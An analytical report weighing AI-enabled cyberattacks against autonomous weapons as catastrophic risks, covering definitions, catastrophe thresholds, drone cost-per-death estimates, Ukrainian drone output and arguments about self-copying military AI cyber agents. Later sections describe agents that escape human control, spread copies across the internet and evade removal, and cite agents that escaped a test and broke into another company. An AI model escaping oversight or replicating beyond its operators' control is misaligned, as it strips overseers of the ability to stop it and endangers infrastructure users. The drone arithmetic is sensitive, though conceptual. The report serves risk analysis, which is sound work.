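# AI-Enabled Cyberattacks and Autonomous Weapons as Catastrophic Risks: How the Two Are Weighed

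## The two threats and the yardsticks used to compare them

AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous weapons are among the dangers people name most often when they ask how AI that exists now or is expected soon could cause a catastrophe. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, AI does a substantial part of the work of breaking into or disrupting computer systems, either alone or by assisting human attackers. An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. The main worry about cyberattacks is that they could shut down a whole country's power, water or hospitals. People also worry that autonomous weapons could kill in numbers that now require an army, or make a larger war more likely.

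Governments, AI developers and charities have limited time and money, so they weigh one threat against the other. They disagree partly because they define each threat differently and have different sizes of disaster in mind.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The U.S. military defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares this definition with competing ones. Campaigners for a treaty mean much the same thing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes these weapons as selecting targets by processing sensor data rather than through human input. As A News explains, the person who launches such a weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit,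 or when and where.

A remotely piloted drone, however advanced, is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target and decides to fire. Software that recommends targets to an officer, who then approves or refuses the strike, is not one either. Just Security cites the war in Iran as a case where AI already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon is fired. An officer with only seconds to spend on each recommendation may approve nearly all of them, which makes the human check weak, but the machine still cannot attack without that approval.

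The definition doesn't require AI either. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who wrote on military AI as a global catastrophic risk for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, trace self-guiding weapons back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War. The catastrophe arguments concern newer and cheaper systems, above all drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another and need little or no human piloting.

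Weapons that could act alone but whose owners do not let them are the hard cases. Anduril, an American defence company, makes drones called the Altius 600 and 700 that can carry out a whole mission unaided, but according to Just Security its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each strike. The Altius is therefore not an autonomous weapon if judged by how it is used, though it looks like one if judged by what it can do. States have now adopted the capability test in the main diplomatic forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a system that can identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human had set the target parameters beforehand or the system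 might only damage objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called a later version of this characterization "workable and principled".

Shortly before the group adopted its final text, its Chair explained how to read it. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, and that delegations had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He also distinguished attacks on a particular formation that the attackers have selected themselves from attacks in which the machine chooses targets within a class. A weapon that makes that choice counts as autonomous. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 parties agreed on these elements in September 2026. The choice between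 a test based on capability and one based on purpose affects any count of such weapons or the deaths they cause, because the capability test covers many systems that a human still supervises closely.

### What makes a cyberattack AI-enabled

AI-enabled cyberattacks range from those a human directs to those an AI carries out by itself. A human hacker might ask a language model to find a flaw in a program or write a convincing fraudulent email, but the hacker still picks the victim and decides each step. An AI cyber agent plans and runs the whole operation, searching a network for weaknesses, breaking in, and choosing what to do next from what it finds. For attacks directed by a human, the useful measure is uplift, meaning how much more success, speed or reach the attacker gains from AI. Assessing an agent also requires measuring how far it gets alone and whether anyone can stop it.

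Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes two differences between AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. First, a cyberattack can take place entirely in the digital domain, so an AI could in theory run one with no human involved. Second, a cyberattack causes harm less directly, because the damage depends on what the target controls. An intruder in a retailer's database can steal card numbers, while one in the control system of a power station or waterworks can make components overheat or valves lock. Discussions of catastrophe therefore concentrate on critical infrastructure, the systems on which daily life depends.

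The category "AI-enabled cyberattack" is broader than "autonomous weapon". It refers to a kind of act, including attacks by a human hacker using a chatbot, whereas "autonomous weapon" refers to a kind of device and excludes a human pilot using an AI targeting aid. Counting incidents alone will therefore make AI-enabled cyberattacks look more common than they would if analysts applied the same standard to both. An AI cyber agent is a closer match for an autonomous weapon.

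U.S. policy treats the two threats separately. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the United States, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from its scope. The threats can still overlap. An attacker who hijacked a fleet of armed drones through their software and used them to kill would be carrying out a cyberattack and an autonomous weapons attack at once.

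### How the two came to be discussed together

The pairing is fairly recent. In 2020, the physicist Anthony Aguirre urged people concerned with catastrophic risk to take autonomous weapons seriously, largely because cheap weapons could kill on a vast scale, but he set cyberweapons aside as a distinct issue. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, covers the two together. It sorts the dangers of AI by cause into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AI, and places autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under the race, in consecutive parts of a chapter on military competition.

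Hendrycks and colleagues argue that catastrophe could come about without any government wanting it. Each military fears falling behind a rival that automates, so each hands more decisions to machines, and everyone ends up less safe. Autonomous weapons worsen this process by letting leaders attack without risking their own soldiers, which removes one of the main political restraints on war. AI also worsens it by making cyberattacks more numerous and harder to trace, so a country might retaliate against the wrong enemy. Both threats can lead to what they call a "flash war", a spiral of automated strikes and counterstrikes too fast for people to interrupt. Their survey, written for a general audience, uses illustrative stories to explain these mechanisms. It assigns them no probabilities and gives no basis for ranking one threat above the other.

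Chin also groups the two, but his reason is that someone who intends mass harm could use either. He analyses cyber offence as one of six catastrophic risks, then mentions autonomous weapons in two lines as a similar risk. He concedes that people do not typically regard cyber risks as catastrophic. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar are among those who think people should, because AI cyber agents might copy themselves and become impossible to contain.

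### How large a disaster has to be

In a hypothetical event, 200,000 people die in one country, either because an AI-enabled attack blacks out the grid through a winter or because drone swarms kill them. Either version would be among the worst disasters of the century, but whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on which of the common yardsticks is used.

The American judge Richard Posner, in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), defined a catastrophe without a number, as an event that people think very unlikely but that would do such great and sudden harm that it would seem unconnected to what came before. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whose early definition Maas and colleagues quote, suggested that a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not qualify as a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would. Maas and colleagues needed a firmer threshold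 because projected deaths in war may reach the hundreds of thousands but go no higher. They chose at least one million deaths, from one event or a series of directly connected events, within minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world. From here on, this report uses "global catastrophe" in this sense unless it says otherwise. Chin sets the threshold at either harm on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order.

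An existential risk, by contrast, threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as an irreversible global dictatorship.

| Yardstick | Verdict on 200,000 deaths in one country | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Posner | Probably a catastrophe | If the deaths came in the middle of a long and bloody war, they would be less of a break with what went before |
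| Bostrom and Ćirković | Undecided | Losses of 10 trillion dollars would make it one |
| Maas and colleagues | Not a global catastrophe | Five such events, directly connected and spread over several regions within a few years |
| Chin | Not on deaths alone | Severe disruption to the global order |
| Existential risk | No | Only extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects |

Posner's test defines a catastrophe as improbable, so the more people expect a crippling cyberattack, the less well it fits the definition, even though it would kill just as many people.

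Advocates often use catastrophic language with no threshold in mind. A Human Rights Watch official speaks of "existential dangers" from autonomous weapons, but the harms the organisation lists, such as unlawful killings and the loss of accountability for them, would be grave even at a few thousand deaths or fewer. Those harms are good reasons for a treaty, but they are not evidence that the weapons could kill a million people.

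### Direct harm, risk factors and causes

A threat can reach these thresholds by doing the damage itself or by acting as a risk factor, which raises the chance of a catastrophe without directly causing it. The standard example is a weapon that makes nuclear war more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues see autonomous weapons as a risk factor, whose existence is not "necessarily a catastrophe in itself" but may be an "on-ramp" to one. Maas and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They judge drone swarms unlikely to be a global catastrophic risk in the near term, but see considerably more potential for one where military AI intersects with nuclear weapons.

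Whether a threat is counted by its direct harm or as a risk factor can matter more than anything else in the comparison. Suppose a weapon kills 500 people a year and also raises the yearly chance of a war with 100 million dead by one tenth of a percentage point. Its direct toll is 500 a year, but its expected toll as a risk factor is 0.001 × 100,000,000, or 100,000 a year. These numbers are invented. In a real case, people could count the direct deaths but would have to guess the increase in the chance of war. A fair comparison also has to treat both threats alike, rather than counting the wars that autonomous weapons might start but only the blackouts that cyberattacks cause, or the reverse. Direct and indirect harm can be hard to separate. Chin classes cyber offence as a first-order risk, one whose harm follows directly, but lists increased international conflict among its consequences.

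The threats can be compared by cause as well as by size. In misuse, someone intends harm, as when an armed group turns captured drones on a village. An accident is unintended, as when a defence system mistakes a fault for an attack and strikes back. In loss of control, the AI itself pursues something its operators did not intend and cannot stop, such as a cyber agent that keeps spreading after its makers try to recall it. Each cause can apply to either threat, and the overviews disagree about which matters most. Chin classifies cyber offence as intentional, while Hendrycks and colleagues place both threats under structural pressure, where competition leads to disaster whatever anyone intends. The practical advice depends on the cause. Checking who uses a powerful model may stop a criminal, but it does little about two armies that automate out of fear of each other.

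### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The size of a threat does not settle how much attention it deserves. Researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the places where effort does the most good, usually add two further criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it, and tractability how far more effort would help. Written as a product, the three give the value of an extra dollar:

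good done per extra dollar = (good done per percent of the problem solved) × (percent solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

The factors represent scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and their intermediate units cancel out. If two threats were equally tractable, but one was twice as large and already received ten times as much money, an extra dollar would do five times as much good if spent on the smaller one.

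The scale of these two threats is hard to compare because people mostly count cyber harm in money and weapon harm in deaths. Bostrom and Ćirković's thresholds imply a rough conversion, though they did not offer it as one. Dividing their 10 trillion dollars by their 10 million deaths gives one million dollars a death. Someone who valued a life at ten million dollars would equate the same 10 trillion with one million deaths, which is the threshold Maas and colleagues use. But their threshold does not include money. A drone war that killed a million people across several regions would meet it even if the economic damage were modest, while a cyberattack that wrecked the world economy and killed 300,000 people would not. Chin's clause about the global order, by contrast, favors counting such a cyberattack.

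Deaths are also harder to attribute to a cyberattack. If a cyberattack cuts the power and a dialysis patient dies two weeks later, an investigator has to estimate how many such patients would have died anyway. War also causes indirect deaths, from hunger and disease, but no such estimate is needed for someone killed by a drone strike. Weapons therefore look like the graver threat when measured by direct deaths, while cyberattacks do when measured by financial losses.

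Either threat can be called neglected, depending on whose attention one measures. Maas and colleagues found that researchers on global catastrophe had given relatively little attention to military AI. Companies spend money every day on protecting their networks, but mostly against theft and extortion, and that spending may do little for a country whose whole grid is under attack. The two threats differ more sharply in tractability. A power company can repair its own defences without a rival's consent, whereas limits on autonomous weapons need the agreement of rival armies, and the CCW decides by consensus. A News reports that at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, the parties extended their expert talks through 2027 and 2028 without deciding whether the result will be binding.

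## The argument from cost and production: autonomous weapons as a means of mass killing

In the Future of Life Institute's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), Anthony Aguirre argues that a large swarm of small drones that find and kill people by themselves would be a weapon of mass destruction. He defines such a weapon as one that lets a single person's decision directly kill many people with very little support. Nuclear weapons meet this definition, but guns, aircraft and tanks don't, because an attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people with them needs roughly ten times as many soldiers.

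Soldiers can also refuse an order to massacre civilians, and a machine that always obeys removes that obstacle. Aguirre expects leaders to use such weapons more readily than nuclear ones. A swarm would leave buildings standing, and it could single out people by ethnic group or uniform, which would make the killing easier for those who ordered it to justify.

His definition of a weapon of mass destruction sets no minimum number of deaths. In the discussion under the essay, he treats 1,000 casualties as enough for a serious weapon of this kind, far below the one million deaths of a global catastrophe. A drone swarm could therefore meet his definition without being able to cause a global catastrophe.

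### Four hundred dollars a death

Aguirre supposes that factories could make small armed drones for 100 dollars each, that half of them would kill someone, and that delivering them would double the cost:

cost per death = (price of a drone × delivery factor) ÷ share of drones that kill = (100 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 400 dollars

At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost 40 million dollars. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against these weapons, made a similar point in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019). He said that a new American tank cost around 9 million dollars and that there were far cheaper ways to kill everyone in a city. By Aguirre's arithmetic, 9 million dollars would be enough to kill 22,500 people.

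None of the three inputs comes from a measurement. Aguirre calls the price plausible with near-future technology and mass manufacture, and he assumes the success rate and the delivery cost. If a drone instead cost 500 dollars and only one in ten killed someone, the cost per death would rise to (500 × 2) ÷ 0.1, or 10,000 dollars, where the factor of 2 covers delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then take a million drones and 1 billion dollars.

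| Price of a drone | Share that kill | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $500 | 50% | $2,000 | 200,000 | $200 million |
| $100 | 10% | $2,000 | 1 million | $200 million |
| $500 | 10% | $10,000 | 1 million | $1 billion |
| $500 | 1% | $100,000 | 10 million | $10 billion |

A fivefold rise in the price of each drone and a fivefold fall in the success rate would increase the total cost equally. But a lower success rate also means the attacker has to build, store and move more drones, so the success rate is the more important assumption. It could also be further from the truth, because small drones have published prices, but nobody has measured how many drones in a huge swarm would kill someone in a city whose residents were running indoors.

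The formula also uses the same success rate throughout an attack. In a real attack, people would take shelter as soon as they understood what was happening, so the rate would fall.

Aguirre compares his figure of 40 million dollars with the cost of nuclear weapons, which he puts at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per warhead after billions spent on development. Maas and colleagues collected lower estimates, including 4.9 million dollars for an American B61 bomb and 48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads. Aguirre cites an estimate of 200,000 deaths from a 100-kiloton strike on San Francisco. If each of the missile's three warheads killed that many people, the missile would cost about 81 dollars per death. A state that already has a nuclear arsenal would therefore save no money by building a swarm. A state without one might save money, because it would avoid the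 billions in development costs and would not need fissile material, which governments control tightly.

### Turchin's conditions for a global catastrophe

Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a draft paper from 2018, set out what would have to be true before autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk. He names four conditions:

- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person, arrives late compared with narrower AI and with advances in manufacturing.
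- Factories can make drones for less than 1 dollar each.
- Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
- The world's militaries come to favour swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

Later in the paper he gives a less exact price of under 10 dollars, "maybe even less than 1 USD", and adds that the drones would need to cover more than a thousand kilometres, perhaps with the help of larger delivery drones.

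Turchin derives the price condition from the cost of killing everyone on Earth with drones. He assumes a population of about 10 billion, one drone per person and no failures. He also assumes that a superpower would spend at most 100 billion dollars on such a weapon, which allows 10 dollars per drone. The cheapest camera drones he found for sale cost 30 dollars, which would put the total at 300 billion dollars before delivery.

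A global catastrophe of one million deaths is ten thousand times smaller than that. With the same 100 billion dollars, an attacker could spend 100,000 dollars per death, which is enough even if drones cost 500 dollars and 99 in 100 fail. Maas and colleagues cite Turchin's figure of under 1 dollar when they discuss how cheap drones would have to become for an attack to reach their threshold of a million deaths, but drones could cost far more than that and still reach it. A terrorist group couldn't afford to kill a million people this way, but a major power might be able to.

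Turchin thinks swarms alone are unlikely to be able to end humanity. He puts the chance at about 1 percent but doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. He thinks swarms are much more likely to add to the destruction of a world war in which states also use nuclear or biological weapons.

### Why Maas and colleagues thought swarms unlikely to reach that scale

Maas and colleagues based their doubts about swarms partly on the supply of drones. They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was much larger, with about 5 million consumer drones sold in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million a year by 2030. They wrote that an attack that killed a million people could become possible if all the commercial supply chains switched to making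 weapons, but they saw little sign of that happening within the next decade.

They also did not think that insect-sized drones would overcome the limit. Engineers might one day build billions of them, but drones that small have too little power, range and carrying capacity to do much more than reconnaissance.

They also question the motive for building a swarm of this size, since a state rich enough to do so can usually obtain weapons that are at least as destructive. They quote the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most larger nuclear weapons.

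Maas and colleagues listed reasons they might be wrong. A government that expected to fight an equally strong opponent might increase production quickly, and in 2020 the U.S. Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones.

### Drone production in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has since shown how fast a country at war can expand production. Independent analysts estimate that it built about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and is on course for 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026). Janes had expected the whole world to buy 2,000 attack drones in a decade. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine built that many drones about every four and a half hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because such forecasts mostly concerned larger and more expensive aircraft. But the Janes forecast is no longer a useful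 guide to how many small armed drones a country can make.

Ukrainian officials give higher numbers. The country's National Security and Defense Council put capacity at more than 8 million first-person view (FPV) drones a year across more than 160 companies, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). A pilot steers an FPV drone through its camera. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, gave a figure of 8 to 9 million in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). President Zelensky has claimed 10 million drones of all kinds and set 20 million as the next goal, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*.

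Some of these figures describe what factories could make if funded, and officials asking allies for money have a reason to emphasise that capacity. The analysts' figure of 5 to 6 million is the safer estimate of actual output, though TechRadar doesn't name the analysts.

In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and had signed contracts for 5.5 times as many, as reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The analysts estimate that the industry as a whole grew by only about half. Both figures could be right if the agency now buys a larger share of what Ukraine makes.

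Other countries make far fewer. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence estimates Russian output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. The article also puts Chinese output at around 2 million, mostly simple civilian models, but this may be too low, since Maas and colleagues report 5 million consumer drones for 2020. UA.News describes an additional Pentagon order for only 1,320 Ukrainian strike drones.

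At Aguirre's success rate of 50 percent, killing a million people would take 2 million drones, and Ukraine built 4 million in 2025. At 10 percent it would take 10 million, which is about what Zelensky claims for a year and nearly double what the analysts expect for 2026. At 1 percent it would take 100 million, far more than any country produces. So the production limit that Maas and colleagues relied on no longer rules out such an attack by a country that has devoted its industry to drones, unless very few of the drones would succeed.

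A Ukrainian minister says drones helped kill or badly wound about 167,000 Russian soldiers by the summer of 2026. If Ukraine used half of the year's estimated drone output in that time, it used about 15 to 18 drones per casualty. This is a rough indication of the success rate, and it doesn't support a rate of one in two. The ratio doesn't apply directly to civilians, however, because many of those drones scouted or struck equipment, and soldiers have jammers and trenches.

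The evidence on price is weaker. The 2026 forum post *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* refers to "$500 drones", but this is a round number from a writer who wants to persuade readers of the danger. Turchin reported that the homemade drones that attacked a Russian base in Syria cost about $200 each. Both figures are higher than Aguirre's $100, but close enough that the success rate still matters more than the price.

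Most of the drones Ukraine mass-produces, however, are not autonomous. A human pilot flies each FPV drone, so attacking with ten times as many at once requires about ten times as many pilots, and Aguirre's argument doesn't apply to these drones. Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues predicted in a 2018 reply to critics, excerpted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), that production would rise sharply once autonomy let one operator launch thousands of drones. In Ukraine, production rose first, but the software for autonomy may follow, since the Kyiv Independent reports that Britain has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

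### Paul Scharre and the "Slaughterbots" film

Much of the public debate about swarms goes back to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017. In the film, palm-sized drones hunt down politicians and students, and an executive boasts that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city.

Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, answered a month later in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film worked well as propaganda but called its story "very much science fiction". He agreed that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions the story needs: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from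 terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He rated these as "questionable, at best" or worse. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions in full.

The assumption about defences affects Aguirre's calculation most directly, because defences lower the success rate. Scharre told Breaking Defense that jamming, microwaves, nets, bullets and other drones can stop small drones, and he has written that chicken wire would defeat the drones in the film. He expects defences to improve as the threat grows, because people will have more reason to pay for them.

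Russell and his co-authors doubted that a good defence would arrive in time. They pointed out that Britain had every reason to find one during the Blitz, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties against its cities, its countermeasures still achieved very little. *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, published in War on the Rocks, judges that swarms aimed at civilian crowds would be nearly impossible to defend against. Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher whose company develops low-cost autonomous drones, calls defence "a hard research problem" and wants governments to fund the research before they need the defences.

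Evidence from recent wars partly supports both sides. According to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, only a small minority of today's drones get past countermeasures, which favours Scharre. But the post also describes the United States spending millions of dollars to intercept drones that cost tens of thousands, so a defender can stop most of an attack and still spend more on each interception than the drone cost. These defences protect troops, ships and bases. Whether a government would protect ordinary streets equally well depends on how much warning it had, so Scharre's argument that investment in defences follows the threat is weakest for a first attack.

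A sceptic who replied to Aguirre's essay pointed out that microdrones selling for about 100 dollars can fly only about 100 metres, while consumer models with a range of 1 to 8 kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. A drone at Aguirre's price may therefore not achieve his success rate. Turchin also thought that the short range of small drones would require large delivery vehicles, which would cost more than the drones. If he is right, delivery would more than double Aguirre's cost estimate.

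The sceptic added that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, that warnings would spread by phone within minutes, and that the batteries would soon run out. Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative. He replied that it assumed attackers would improve little while defenders protected every vulnerable place, and that even then everyone would have to live with the expense and the fear. The sceptic answered that defenders can improve too. Neither had test results, and the success rate in Aguirre's formula depends on which of them is right.

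The two camps are closer on terrorism than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre thinks nobody can keep crude autonomous drones away from terrorists. Russell agrees that no agency could find everyone who builds a few, and says the real barrier is mass production. Aguirre accepted, in the exchange under his essay, that small states that make or buy swarms are a far greater danger than terrorist groups, though he warned that weapons sold to a government can end up with someone else. The sceptic in that exchange thought it unrealistic that a military would build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists.

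Russell proposes a treaty banning these weapons and an inspectorate, perhaps modelled on the one for chemical weapons, to look for secret mass production. Ukraine's experience makes such inspection harder than it looked in 2019. Inspectors might once have treated a factory making 100,000 small armed drones as a warning sign, but factories now make lawful, human-piloted drones by the million, and an inspector may need to examine the software to tell them from autonomous ones.

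Analysts can base their arguments about drone swarms on prices and production figures, but there is no comparable cost per death for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which kill less directly. However, an attacker using a swarm has to buy and transport every drone and replace it after one use, whereas software can copy itself at almost no cost.

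## The argument from replication: AI cyber agents that cannot be contained

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that military AI cyber agents could cause a catastrophe because software can copy itself. They argue that an agent that escaped human control could spread across the internet faster than anyone could remove it, and keep attacking power, water and fuel supplies. They think such an agent would not have to be cleverer than people, and that someone could assemble it from models that existed in 2025 or would follow within a few years.

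They use Posner's definition of catastrophe and note that he put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a death toll of a million.

### What governments want from such an agent

The argument starts with states, many of which already use cyber weapons to attack or threaten critical infrastructure because disruption and the prospect of civilian deaths give them leverage over a rival. Dubber and Lazar infer that a military agent would target electricity, fuel and water from the start. They also think a state might build one as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate by itself if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect some governments to field agents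 before testing them properly, because each fears falling behind.

There is good evidence that states want access to these targets. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have entered American critical infrastructure, as Axios' *The Big One* (2026) notes. The dead hand is more speculative, because Dubber and Lazar argue for it by analogy with nuclear deterrence and name no state that has planned one.

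Military researchers have, however, accepted the loss of human control in defensive agents. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), the chair of a NATO research group described software that would run inside an army vehicle and destroy hostile programs. He accepted that human control "will often be impossible" because battlefield communications fail and soldiers lack the time and skill to step in. The same reasoning applies to an attacking agent that has to work inside an enemy's network without contact with its makers.

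Dubber and Lazar's argument also requires such an agent to be feasible. In 2025 they judged that AI tools could do every part of a cyberattack alone or almost alone except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the target's network and does it. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent.

### Why a rogue drone stops and a rogue program may not

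An autonomous weapon that escapes its operators can do only limited damage before it runs out of fuel or ammunition, or breaks down. Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. They concede that a single AI agent in a single data centre is just as fragile, because someone can switch it off. The danger begins once it has placed copies in many countries. It might work out that copying helps it finish its task, or its makers might design it to copy itself. It could also run as one model spread over many machines, with spare components stored elsewhere, so that it recovers when defenders take some offline. Dubber and Lazar write that defenders could not be sure they had removed it until they had found every fragment.

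Defenders can make progress without that certainty, provided they remove copies faster than the remaining ones multiply:

copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + new copies per copy − share removed)

Suppose there are 10,000 copies, each making 0.2 new ones a day on average, and defenders remove 30 percent a day. The number falls by 10 percent a day, and the last copy disappears after about three months. If defenders remove only 10 percent a day, the number grows by 10 percent a day and doubles in about a week. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for an AI agent loose on the internet. This part of the comparison with physical weapons is sound, because drones don't copy themselves and every loss shrinks the swarm for good.

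The comparison is less fair in another way, because it compares one rogue weapon with a population of agents. The swarms that Aguirre worries about contain hundreds of thousands of drones. Their batteries limit how long an attack lasts, but even a short attack could kill a great many people, whereas a cyber agent might survive for years without killing anyone.

Software, too, depends on supplies that can run out, such as chips, electricity and a working network. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread over distant machines would run slowly, since its parts have to exchange data over unreliable links, though they expect well-funded states to solve this. The agent also needs security flaws to enter new machines. Defenders can repair a flaw once they know of it, so the agent can keep spreading only if it finds new flaws about as fast as defenders fix the old ones.

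### Fragility, detection and a ban

One of the three objections Dubber and Lazar answer is that large AI models still fail in unfamiliar situations, and an enemy can deliberately feed them false information, so an unsupervised agent would stall or attack the wrong thing. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and carries its own labels. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread by themselves in 2017, did more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt.

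Those two programs show that simple software can spread around the world. But they did much the same thing everywhere, whereas the agent in this argument has to plan, hide and choose new targets for months. Earlier in the paper, Dubber and Lazar warn that success in hacking contests is weak evidence of success on real networks, because the contests are "legible" and real networks are messy. That warning is in tension with the reply. Still, an agent that makes mistakes isn't necessarily safer, since it might mistakenly shut down a hospital that its makers had told it to avoid. Such an agent is less likely to last for months, but it could still cause a serious accident in a short time.

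A second objection is that the most capable models are very large, so defenders might notice the traffic when one copies itself. Dubber and Lazar point to four data breaches, including those at the insurer Anthem and the telephone company AT&T, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without being detected in time. They also expect a well-designed agent to copy itself selectively rather than everywhere at once.

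This reply is more convincing about copying than about what happens afterwards. A thief can leave after taking the data, but an agent has to stay on the machines and keep computing, which uses chips and electricity that somebody pays for. The owner of the machines therefore has a reason to investigate the bill. The breaches make it plausible that some copies would survive in neglected parts of the internet, but a few hidden copies on weak machines may not be able to attack much.

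The last objection is that states could ban these agents, much as they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar think a ban would fail because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and because a state that shows inspectors the flaws it relies on makes those flaws useless. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the U.S. National Security Agency, which criminals were soon using. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent, but they give no evidence for that.

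They argue persuasively that a ban couldn't be the main protection. But they also ask governments not to give such agents to proxy groups, and nobody could verify compliance with that either. States might respect a narrow rule against releasing agents that copy themselves, since such an agent could return to attack the country that built it. Verification is harder for cyber agents than for autonomous weapons, because weapons inspectors at least have factories to visit.

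### Amodei's botnet

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described a similar danger in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

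He started from an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He imagined agents that were much more capable but similarly misaligned, meaning that they pursued something their makers had not intended. He presented the result as a worry, gave no probability, and did not describe how the agents would get from one company's servers to the whole internet. The claim also supports the essay's argument for slowing AI development.

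Amodei's agents belong to a company rather than an army, so he doesn't need Dubber and Lazar's premise that governments will build weapons against infrastructure. But that premise was also their reason for expecting the agent to attack power and water. An agent that depends on hijacked computers needs electricity, which gives it some reason not to attack the power supply.

Security specialists were divided. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that AI agents' need for a model and a great deal of computing was "a clear leash we've never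 had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little once it exists. The provider of a commercial model can watch the agents and cut them off, and an attacker who uses a model that anyone can download still has to pay for computing.

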